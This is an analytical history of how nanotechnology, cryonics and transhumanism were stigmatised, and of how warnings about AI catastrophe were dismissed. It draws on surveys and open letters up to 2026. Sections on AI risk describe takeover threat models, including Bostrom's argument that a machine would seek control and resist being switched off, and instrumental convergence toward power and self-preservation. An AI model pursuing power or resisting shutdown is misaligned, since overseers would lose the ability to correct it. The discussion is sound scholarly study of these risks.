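The disagreement over chemistry does less to explain why the dispute became so heated when it did. Smalley had spoken at Foresight's conferences while disagreeing with its founder, Drexler, and the calls to break with the "lunatic fringe" came only after Joy had made the danger famous. Smalley openly made the connection in a remark that Drexler quotes, saying that the government programme should go forward and that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology.

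Scientists also treated the promises and dangers of the vision unequally. A 1999 government brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which is close to what Drexler had promised and Smalley would soon call impossible. Some of the enthusiasm was consistent with rejecting assemblers, since Smalley expected great things from carbon nanotubes, which don't depend on them. But anyone who rejected assemblers on chemical grounds alone should have objected to the brochure as loudly as to grey goo.

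The two explanations are compatible. Doubts about the chemistry explain why most scientists did not believe in assemblers. The money helps explain why they put so much effort into saying so, and why they disputed the dangers more than the promises. Gieryn's point about bad faith applies to Smalley, who could have sincerely believed every objection and still had a professional reason to publish it. One case cannot show how often this happens in other fields.

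The scientists did not fully succeed. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that boundary-work is weaker when an idea is already part of popular culture. Scientists could keep futurists out of a workshop but could not control novels and films, and many people thought the scientists' own talk of revolution sounded much like Drexler's.

The futurists came under similar pressure. In January 2004 Peterson told Foresight's supporters that the positive uses of molecular nanotechnology needed "a lot more emphasis". She and Drexler urged them to say less about self-replication so that people would take the institute seriously. Drexler also had a technical reason, which was that he no longer thought self-replication was necessary. In October 2005 the institute adopted a new mission, "to ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and gave more attention to uses only a few years away.

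## Why transhumanism and cryonics were ridiculed

If machines could build objects molecule by molecule, as Drexler proposed, they might also repair a frozen body. Cryonicists, who hoped to escape death by being frozen, therefore took an early interest in the idea. In June 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation* came out, the cryonicist Mike Darwin told a meeting of cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, that cryonicists were counting on molecular engineering. According to Darwin's *Cold War* (1991), one of the cryobiologists shouted back, "that will never happen; pure science fiction!"

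Some critics of cryonics and the wider transhumanist movement objected to the biology, but many others said that supporters had invented a religion, could not face death, or had too much money.

### From cryonics to Humanity+

Farman describes cryonics as the place where space enthusiasts, biologists, science fiction fans and computer scientists first came together. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) dates cryonics to 1962, when two Americans separately wrote books urging people to freeze the dead. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, became famous for the idea, while Evan Cooper organised the first conference and newsletter. Hopes for AI were part of cryonics from the start, because both men had read about the new computers and expected thinking machines to repair the frozen bodies. Ettinger called these machines "robot surgeons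 of the future".

In California in the late 1980s, a British philosophy student who had renamed himself Max More founded a journal and an institute with a friend who went by Tom Morrow. They named both Extropy, meaning the opposite of entropy, or disorder. The Extropians wanted to live indefinitely and upload their minds, and many of them saw government as an obstacle. More later ran Alcor, an American cryonics organisation that had more than 1,000 members and 150 frozen bodies by 2018.

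The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce founded in 1998, was more academic and more politically varied than the Extropy Institute. Farman writes that the association came after the institute dissolved, but the two must have overlapped, because *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology* (Bendle, 2002) describes a conference that the institute held at Berkeley in 1999. The association had about 5,000 members by 2007, and in its own surveys people on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. It renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009.

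A third group formed around the Singularity, the mathematician Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when machines smarter than humans start rapidly improving themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that such a machine might be hostile or indifferent to people, and wanted to make sure the first one was friendly.

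### A religion for atheists

Critics of the Singularity called it "the rapture of the nerds", after the Rapture, an event in which some American Protestants believe God will soon lift the faithful to heaven. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the joke as a book title in 2012.

The sociologist Bendle made the same charge at length. He called More's belief in a coming posthuman age "clearly millenarian", meaning that it resembled religious expectations that a perfect world is about to begin. He found it ironic that people who ridiculed gods and miracles held such a belief. He also placed transhumanism in the same American tradition as Christian Science and Scientology, and called its embrace of science "cultish".

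*Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025) quotes More's reply that transhumanism means "taking personal charge of creating better futures rather than hoping or praying". On this view, the movement differs from a religion in its methods, whatever its goals. The association's 2007 survey partly supports this view. Over nine in ten members expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine help, but about a third described themselves as religious or spiritual in some way. There is also a Mormon Transhumanist Association.

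Jeffrey interviewed transhumanists and found the same division. One was openly hostile to religion. Another, who led a religious transhumanist group, said religion had "deeply informed" the movement's origins and named the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who hoped science would raise the dead. Three said transhumanism had helped them through a crisis of faith.

James Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the World Transhumanist Association, accepts much of the comparison. He traces transhumanist hopes through the Enlightenment to religious visions of a perfected world, and has called the Singularity Institute's plan for a friendly AI "messianic". But he still wants longer and healthier lives, and thinks governments should pursue them through research, safety rules and public health care.

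A forecast can resemble a religious promise and still come true. Religions promised to heal the sick long before doctors had antibiotics. But the resemblance is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, because people tend to accept weak evidence for something they badly want. Bendle's most useful complaint is that transhumanist writers present tentative or unlikely claims as scientific probabilities or even certainties. Readers can test this by looking up the papers those writers cite, and the complaint may hold for some claims but not others.

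The word "cult" adds little to the case against transhumanism and cryonics. In 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky used it in a letter asking California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics, which he called a "gruesome practice, or rather cult". The word usually means a group whose leader controls the members and punishes dissent. Transhumanists have quarrelled too openly for the movement as a whole to fit that description. In 2009, for example, libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned to push the left off the World Transhumanist Association's board. A smaller group within the movement could still be a cult, which would make its members' testimony less reliable, but they could be right about what freezing does to cells.

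### Fear of death

In a 1981 draft statement, Harold Meryman, then president of the Society for Cryobiology, charged that the "sole motivation" for freezing corpses was the remote hope of avoiding death.

Cryonicists could agree that they are motivated by a wish not to die and ask what is wrong with that. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* quotes a terminally ill girl who asked the High Court in England to let her be frozen, writing "I'm only 14 years old and I don't want to die". The court approved the arrangements. Few people would have called her wish irrational if she had wanted chemotherapy. The two cases differ in their chance of success, so the argument depends on whether cryonics is biologically feasible.

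Transhumanists also reply that their critics are the ones rationalizing death. In a 2005 story by Bostrom, a dragon eats thousands of people a day, and respected members of the kingdom explain that this is natural and gives life meaning. Engineers eventually kill the dragon with a missile. One of Jeffrey's interviewees similarly argued that religions taught people to see death as good because there was no alternative. Perhaps they did, but this argument, like the critics', explains why people hold a belief, and it doesn't show that anyone can avoid death. Surveys give only mixed support to the idea that fear of death draws people to cryonics.

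### A hobby of privileged men

Bendle noticed that More used "we" when writing about the future, as if he spoke for all humanity. Bendle thought More spoke for a small, affluent minority in rich countries, while millions of Africans were dying of AIDS without any treatment they could afford.

This objection bears on whether people should want a technology and who will get it, though not on whether it will work. Transhumanists have taken it seriously. Bostrom wrote that the movement must make enhancements available "as widely and as affordably as possible". Farman notes that Hughes has tried to distance socially progressive transhumanism from Silicon Valley's billionaires.

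The history of AIDS treatment partly supports both sides. HIV drugs now reach about 30 million people, so medical technology did not fail the poor in the way Bendle suggested it would. But prices fell only after years of pressure from campaigners and governments, and competition from generic manufacturers. Hughes, who thinks access depends on politics, can explain this more easily than the Extropians can.

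### Bad biology

Arthur Rowe, who edited the journal *Cryobiology*, liked to say that reviving a frozen person was like turning "hamburger back into a cow", meaning that the damage could not be undone. Of the common charges against cryonics, only this one bears directly on whether it can work, and cryonicists have answered it in detail.

Persidsky wrote that small sacs of enzymes inside cells break down very soon after death, and that the enzymes then digest everything the cell needs to live. But Darwin cites a 1972 experiment in which most of these sacs in poisoned liver cells were still intact four hours later. On Australian television in 1990, the fertility specialist Alan Trounson said that ice forms inside the cells of a frozen body and wrecks them. In reply, Darwin cites the cryobiologist Peter Mazur, who wrote in a review that if cooling is slow enough, water leaves the cell before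 it can freeze, and the ice forms outside. Human lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, freeze internally only if they cool faster than about 40°C a minute, while cryonicists were cooling bodies by 3 or 4°C an hour.

Darwin picked exchanges that he thought he had won. He seems to have been right on these two points, and the experts were careless outside their own specialities, but this is only weak support for cryonics. Dehydration and high salt concentrations damage cells that lose their water. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a 2022 review, adds that the protective chemicals can be toxic and that large organs are prone to cracking at very low temperatures.

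*Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* sets out the cryonicists' case in four steps:

- Deep cold can all but stop chemical change for centuries.
- Protective chemicals can reduce or prevent ice by turning the body's fluids into a kind of glass.
- Doctors declare people dead before the damage to their cells is irreversible.
- Future technology could in theory reverse damage that nobody can reverse now.

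Scientists can test the first three in a laboratory. The fourth is a forecast, and the whole case depends on it.

Meryman's draft said there was no confirmed report of anyone preserving an intact animal organ in this way. But in 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys they had stored in a glass-like state for up to 100 days, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. Reviving a person would be harder because the brain would have to keep their memories, whereas a kidney only has to filter blood.

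Some specialists do not think revival is impossible. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, reports surveys in which the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and the median doctor gave a 25% chance of eventual revival. These figures are second-hand, and the first assumes good preservation, which many patients will not get. Still, both are well above the figure of zero in an early draft of the Society for Cryobiology's statement.

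Later critics have been more careful. In CMAJ (2012), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the cryobiologist John Baust said that people who sign up are "really buying a lottery ticket". Christine Gaspar, a nurse who led the Cryonics Society of Canada, replied that being frozen was "the second worst thing that can happen" to someone who was going to die anyway. Baust and Gaspar could agree about the odds of revival and still disagree about whether cryonics is worth the money.

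### What the name cost

The Australian writer Russell Blackford described transhumanism's reputation in a 2004 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He had written sympathetically about AI, mind uploading and life extension since about 1997, and he thought it fair when a commentator called him a "transhumanist technophile". But after a brief period of enthusiasm, he had refused to call himself a transhumanist.

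Transhumanism was ridiculed partly because it seemed to appeal mainly to "young white males with computers". A more serious reason was its association with eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, which had led to forced sterilisation in North America and to Nazi crimes. Blackford complained that the philosopher Walter Glannon had relied only on this association, without giving an argument, when he called the idea of improving the species repugnant. Blackford thought that anyone who joined the movement risked looking naive at best, and at worst like someone who would keep company with Nazi doctors.

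Blackford concluded that the transhumanist movement would become respectable only if many prominent people publicly identified with it, and he ended the essay by joining. If he was right, the stigma tends to sustain itself, because sympathisers with a reputation to protect stay away. The visible members are then those who care least about seeming odd, which makes the movement look odder.

This is one person's account, and Blackford kept publishing throughout. But the problem seems to have persisted. Jeffrey's study, published two decades later, includes a section called "'T' is for Toxic" on the history of the movement's organisations.

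### A rule against freezing the dead

From September 1982, a written rule allowed the Society for Cryobiology to exclude cryonicists. By a two-thirds vote, its governors could refuse membership to, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they considered detrimental to the Society. The Society's *Bylaws* (1995) still listed, as an example of such conduct, engaging in or promoting "any practice or application of freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". Members had to receive 14 days' notice and could petition the governors before the vote.

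*Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a blog post that collects the documents, reports that 92% of voters supported the new by-laws. Roughly 180 of the Society's 395 or so members voted, or about 46%.

The members also approved a policy statement, which went through several drafts. One said that the prospects of reviving a frozen human were "zero", and another said that selling the service "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". A note with the documents attributes both to Meryman. In March 1982 the British cryobiologist David Pegg suggested replacing "zero" with "infinitesimally low". The final version said only that the knowledge needed for revival did not exist, and that freezing a body was "an act of faith, not science". According to the blog post, the Society toned the statement down because Darwin had threatened to sue. The final version was easier to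 defend, because cryobiologists could say with authority that nobody knew how to revive a frozen body, but they had no special knowledge of what medicine might achieve in 500 years.

### Why the cryobiologists wanted it

Mazur stated their reasons most clearly in a letter to the Society's lawyer in about 1986. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, and he disliked the publicity and the fact that cryonicists charged for the service. He also feared that a link with them would damage "a legitimate field of science" and the careers of the people in it, and that members would leave the Society.

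Those fears were reasonable. The field was tiny, and members of the public often called cryobiologists to ask about being frozen. Cryonics had also just had a scandal. Shoffstall recounts that in 1979 people discovered nine abandoned bodies, thawed and decomposed, in a crypt in Chatsworth, California, where a cryonics society had promised to keep them frozen.

Mazur's letter also shows that the Society was judging more than the science. He divided the "body-freezers" into three categories. Those who privately shared the aims of cryonics but behaved as ordinary cryobiologists caused little concern. Those who gave "the most problem" did adequate scientific work but belonged publicly to cryonics organisations. If the Society had been worried about bad research, it would have had less trouble with this group than with any other. This was boundary-work, much like the Edinburgh anatomists' treatment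 of phrenology.

The Society had already acted on that worry. In 1985 cryonicists presented research on cooling dogs after replacing their blood. The Society's board then voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the two abstracts, because publication "would be detrimental to the Society". Darwin adds that the Society's president and treasurer had defended the paper, and that the cryonicists had agreed to leave out their affiliation. A professional body can reasonably refuse to endorse the sale of an unproven service, but withholding an experiment on dogs because of who carried it out is much harder to justify.

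### How far to trust the cryonicists' account

Most of these details come from Darwin, who calls himself one of the "generals" in the war he describes and warns readers about his prejudices. He says relations were once friendly. When a New York group froze its first patient in 1968, Rowe advised it by telephone, and Baust accepted research money from two Texan supporters of cryonics. Darwin attributes the later hostility to envy of the publicity cryonics received, ignorance of how it worked, and a wish for it to fail. As evidence of that wish, he quotes a 1978 letter in which Meryman called the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing".

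He also reports a theory that he was partly to blame. In 1981 he showed slides of a freezing to about 15 people at the Society's annual meeting, at the invitation of the scientist chairing the session. A sympathetic cryobiologist told him that a false rumour then spread that the slides showed surgeons cutting off heads, and that the Society's officers were alarmed at how a reporter might have described it.

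Some of Darwin's claims are more reliable than others. The Society's by-laws confirm that the rule existed, although its vice-president denied this on American television in 1989. Darwin quotes the Mazur letter and the board's minutes at length, and the other side could have challenged a misquotation. Cryonics magazine (1982), a supporters' publication, reported at the time that the governors had argued about cryonics for several hours that March. Other stories depend on private conversations or unnamed people. In one, a manufacturer stopped selling storage tanks to cryonicists because Meryman threatened a boycott. In another, a supervisor threatened to dismiss a researcher over his links with cryonics. The researcher had signed up to be frozen and already wore his identification bracelet on his ankle to avoid comment. Both stories are plausible, but readers cannot check them.

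Shoffstall is more independent, but he relied on archives that Darwin and other cryonicists opened to him, and his history stops in 1979. He did write at length about the Chatsworth bodies, the most damaging episode in the movement's past, so the access does not seem to have made his account flattering.

Cryonics magazine (2018) reports that the Society for Cryobiology dropped the words about freezing the dead from its by-laws in a revision announced that January. The governors can still expel people for "misrepresenting the science of cryobiology". In a new statement that September, the Society called cryonics "speculation or hope, not science", where its earlier statement had used the word "faith".

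Some cryonicists blame the Society for Cryobiology for the shortage of research on cryonics. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* repeats this claim, but its source is Alcor, a cryonics organization. Stigma may well have kept some scientists away. If so, the lack of evidence for cryonics is partly a result of its reputation. But cryobiologists had their own reasons to work on preserving organs for transplant, the problem that cryonics most needs solved, and progress there was slow too.

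### Stigma by association

Cryonics, life extension, nanotechnology and the fear of uncontrolled AI are separate subjects, and a person could accept one and reject the rest. But many of the same people worked on several of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' email list in the 1990s, before either was known for work on AI risk. The investor Peter Thiel funded much of the Singularity Institute's work and also research on ageing. Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2005.

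Subjects that attract the same people can come to share a reputation. A scientist who first heard of AI risk from someone who planned to be frozen might reasonably have wondered about that person's judgment. But critics have often linked subjects too loosely. Bendle's list of groups that represented the posthuman movement includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Cryonicists complained in *Cryonics* magazine (2016) that "The False Science of Cryonics", a 2015 article in *MIT Technology Review*, confused freezing people with uploading their minds.

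Some supporters of cryonics still link it to AI safety. In an essay that the Cryonics Society summarises, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that brain preservation could make AI safer. He suggests that society would feel less pressure to rush towards powerful AI in search of cures if dying people had some hope of reaching future medicine. Readers who think cryonics is absurd may well think less of AI safety after seeing this argument.

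### The TESCREAL label

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named these connections TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, in a tradition going back to Fedorov, hope humanity will spread through space. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

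In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, money and ideals, that the ideals descend from 20th-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to build machines as capable as humans. They say the race harms people now, while talk of utopia or extinction helps companies avoid responsibility.

The link to eugenics has some basis. Farman describes Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism", as a biologist with eugenicist visions. There is also more recent evidence of racism on the mailing lists. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

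Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL argument resembled a conspiracy theory. They objected that it merged groups with very different politics and ignored a left-wing tradition of optimism about technology. In the movement's own surveys, most members were not libertarians, which supports their point about politics.

Tracing an idea to its origins can't show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use, including those who study discrimination. The origins of the TESCREAL movements are also a poor guide to what their members think about AI. Kurzweil wants superhuman machines, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building them. Both views come from the same circle, so its history can't be a reason to reject one and accept the other.

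The origins of an idea are better evidence of its proponents' assumptions than of whether it is true. Bostrom's transhumanism helps explain why his definition of existential risk includes a future without posthumans. The email is a fair reason to ask whose interests he had in mind when he wrote about humanity's future, but it has no bearing on whether people could switch off a dangerous machine.

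A shared history also affects how much weight agreement deserves. If ten people who learned about AI risk from the same email list all say the danger is great, they may be repeating one argument rather than reaching the same conclusion independently. A warning from someone who came to the subject by another route, as Yoshua Bengio did after decades of building AI systems, is stronger evidence.

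## How warnings about AI catastrophe were dismissed, and by whom

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, asked a panel of experts whether people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and suggested reassuring the public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a letter warning that AI might soon develop faster than anyone could understand or control.

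Some critics dismissed warnings about AI catastrophe by picking out a step in the reasoning and explaining why they thought it was wrong. Others described the people giving the warnings as science fiction fans, salesmen or amateurs, which can be true even when the reasoning is sound.

### Arguments and labels

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) contains the fullest list of objections to warnings about AI risk, compiled by a computer scientist who rejects them. Yampolskiy sorted about 35 objections into six groups: priorities (the danger is far off, or other problems matter more), technical objections (superintelligence is impossible, or people could always switch it off), safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous objections, such as the hope that regulation will prevent any problems. He answers most of them in a few lines. He acknowledges that he would benefit if AI safety research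 flourished.

He also labels the sceptics, sorting them into non-experts, experts in the wrong subject, professional doubters, people who have not read the literature and people with money at stake. He compares them to people who deny climate change, though he concedes that the evidence about future AI is weaker because nobody can test a machine that does not exist. He accuses them of rejecting a "scientific consensus", but it is mostly the consensus of AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were worried, and he says elsewhere that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical.

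Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks speculation about AI from the other side and also mixes arguments with labels. Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, objects that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close machines are to superintelligence, which is a fair criticism of confident forecasts. He also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This misses Bostrom's argument, in which the machine seeks control only as a means, because it cannot achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Much of the rest is about people. Grba notes that most scholars of existential risk are white men from rich countries, and that one prominent effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Neither fact affects whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

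The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has also done both. Yampolskiy quotes him arguing that humans want power because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. LeCun wrote that engineers would have to be extremely talented, yet careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards, to make a robot that would destroy everything in its path to fetch a coffee. This is a real argument, and a reply has to explain why capable engineers might fail. The machine learning researcher David Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), suggests that they might knowingly take the risk. He thinks many people would use a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone.

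In 2023 LeCun also called "AI doomism" nearly indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. The comparison doesn't help anyone check what the robot would do. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) goes further and argues that the warnings matter less for policy because they resemble end-times stories, but that conclusion does not follow from the resemblance.

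Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of ifs and fails if any one of them fails. If six independent steps are each 70% likely, for example, the chance that all of them happen is only about 12%. But a 12% chance of extinction would still be alarming, and the calculation covers only one scenario. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the total risk would be almost 10%. Shermer also told Yudkowsky that lightning and peanut allergies were more likely to kill a person than AI. That comparison relies on past deaths, which cannot measure the danger from a future machine.

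### The danger is too far away

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison became famous because it made the worry sound absurd without denying that the problem might arise one day.

The best argument for delaying work on AI safety is that early work may be useless. An engineer in 1900 who tried to make air travel safe would have known nothing about jet engines or radar. Some sceptics argue similarly that researchers cannot make a superintelligent machine safe until they have one to experiment on.

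The AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what people would breathe there. Yampolskiy adds that safety may take longer to develop than the machine. If a danger is expected in 40 years and protection takes 30 years to develop, people have only ten years to spare, and none if the danger arrives ten years early.

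Researchers' forecasts of AI have been inconsistent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

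The researchers also expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026. One bad forecast is a strong argument against delaying safety work on the grounds that experts expect a long wait, though it does not show that superintelligence is close. In Field's survey of AI specialists, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

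### The idea comes from science fiction

Grba makes the fullest case that fiction has distorted the debate. Many engineers grew up reading science fiction, so some ideas may seem natural to them because they are popular, not because there is evidence for them. Novelists and screenwriters also choose machines for their dramatic value rather than their likelihood. Journalists add to the confusion. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a study of British news coverage, Horváthová (2025) notes that stories about AI often refer to the same fictional plots.

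This may explain why a robot uprising gets more attention than a duller failure, such as software that slowly takes over decisions nobody can reverse. But an idea isn't less plausible because it appeared in a novel, since novelists wrote about Moon landings before anyone attempted one. Bostrom's story of the calculating machine does not depend on robots or malice. Yampolskiy says that people who work on AI safety worry little about literal Terminators, and he suspects that the films have made many AI researchers averse to the whole subject.

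Some advocates changed how they spoke to avoid this reaction. Yampolskiy passes on advice to cite respected scientists and earlier technologies such as nuclear power, and to avoid science fiction and overly vivid disasters. Drexler and Peterson had similarly told their supporters to say less about self-replicating machines. The advice may make a warning more respectable, but it also makes the danger harder to picture.

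### It draws attention from present harms

Some critics accept that future AI might be dangerous but want people to talk about present problems instead. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". Their most concrete example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the governor rejected in 2024. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for harm. It referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and critics said such bills turned American lawmakers' attention towards speculation.

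Lawmakers have limited time, so the objection that extinction warnings distract them from present harms is stronger than the claim that frightened people stop caring about other harms, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against. To support the objection, critics would need to name a law on present harms that failed because legislators were busy with extinction. The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction claim lacks empirical support. That does not prove the claim false, but critics have to supply the evidence. Safety tests and legal liability meant to prevent catastrophe could also help people whom AI harms today.

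In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine does exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI.

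### The people giving the warnings are not experts

For years the best-known people warning about AI did not build it themselves. Bostrom is a philosopher and Yudkowsky has no degree. Researchers who build AI systems know how often those systems fail at simple tasks, and may reasonably distrust forecasts from people who have never built one. In 2017 the computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin called the probability of runaway machine intelligence "exceedingly small" in the foreseeable future and said that most leading AI researchers agreed.

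*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, describes a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference. Assuming that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

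Grace and colleagues asked about extinction more directly in 2023, using three wordings for different groups:

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% |

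The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet its median is twice the median for AI advances in general. YouGov's polls of the public showed the same inconsistency, so expertise does not seem to prevent it.

Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it. The invitations were vague about the subject and Grace and colleagues offered $50, which should have limited how much worried people were overrepresented. A larger problem is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of the actual danger, but much better evidence against the claim that AI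 researchers consider it negligible.

Yampolskiy applies the same objection to most AI researchers, who he says are experts in the wrong subject. An expert on cement, he writes, does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. But whether a system could escape control depends partly on what such systems can do, and the people who build them know most about that. His stronger argument is that a person can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

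### Why AI researchers were slow to engage

Many researchers saw some danger, but few spoke about it. In April 2023, after ten years in the field, Krueger wrote that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Researchers had lived through several waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing. By 2012 most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in building human-level intelligence, and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

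In the 1950s, researchers openly aimed to build machines that could match the most advanced human thought. Horváthová writes that most such projects had ended by the turn of the century because progress was slow and researchers no longer wanted to be associated with such ambitious claims. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were concerned about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction.

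Researchers may also have misread one another. Krueger says he had heard the arguments about uncontrollable AI early on, but assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry. If many researchers think this way, they reassure one another by staying silent. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, even though the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

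Krueger also thinks that AI researchers often don't know the arguments. Field's survey gives this some support. Of the specialists, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else, so they could account for much of the pattern. Reading about the danger also hardly changed the specialists' views, though it should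 have if ignorance were the main cause.

Some researchers also had technical reasons for doubt. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists, and a researcher who doubts that they could has little reason to study how to control such a system. Researchers who had watched several confident predictions fail were also right to be cautious about the next one.

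Money may have mattered too. Yampolskiy reports that after he co-wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers got in touch because they feared for the field's funding. He lists "keep it quiet" among the common objections. Nanotechnology researchers also feared for their funding when grey goo became famous. Krueger is probably right about why the subject was embarrassing, but says too little about funding and honest doubts about the technology.

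### From outside the field to inside the companies

The subject lost its fringe status gradually, and open letters record some of the steps:

| Date | What the letter asked for | Leaders of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research to make AI safe and beneficial | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Elon Musk signed, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
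| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The heads of all three signed |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | None had signed that month |
| July 2026 | American support for international tools to control the pace of AI development | The head of Anthropic and several companies' chief scientists signed |

The 2015 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It spoke of AI's "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, which made it easy for cautious researchers to sign. In 2017 even LeCun agreed to a set of principles for developing AI safely, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

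The pause letter of March 2023 was much blunter. Its signatories, who included Bengio and Russell, asked whether people should create "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Soon afterwards a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill "literally everyone on Earth". According to Krueger, Jean-Pierre could not help laughing. The statement on extinction followed that May.

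The 2025 letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far fewer, but they came from AI insiders. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and more than 1,300 by early August. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

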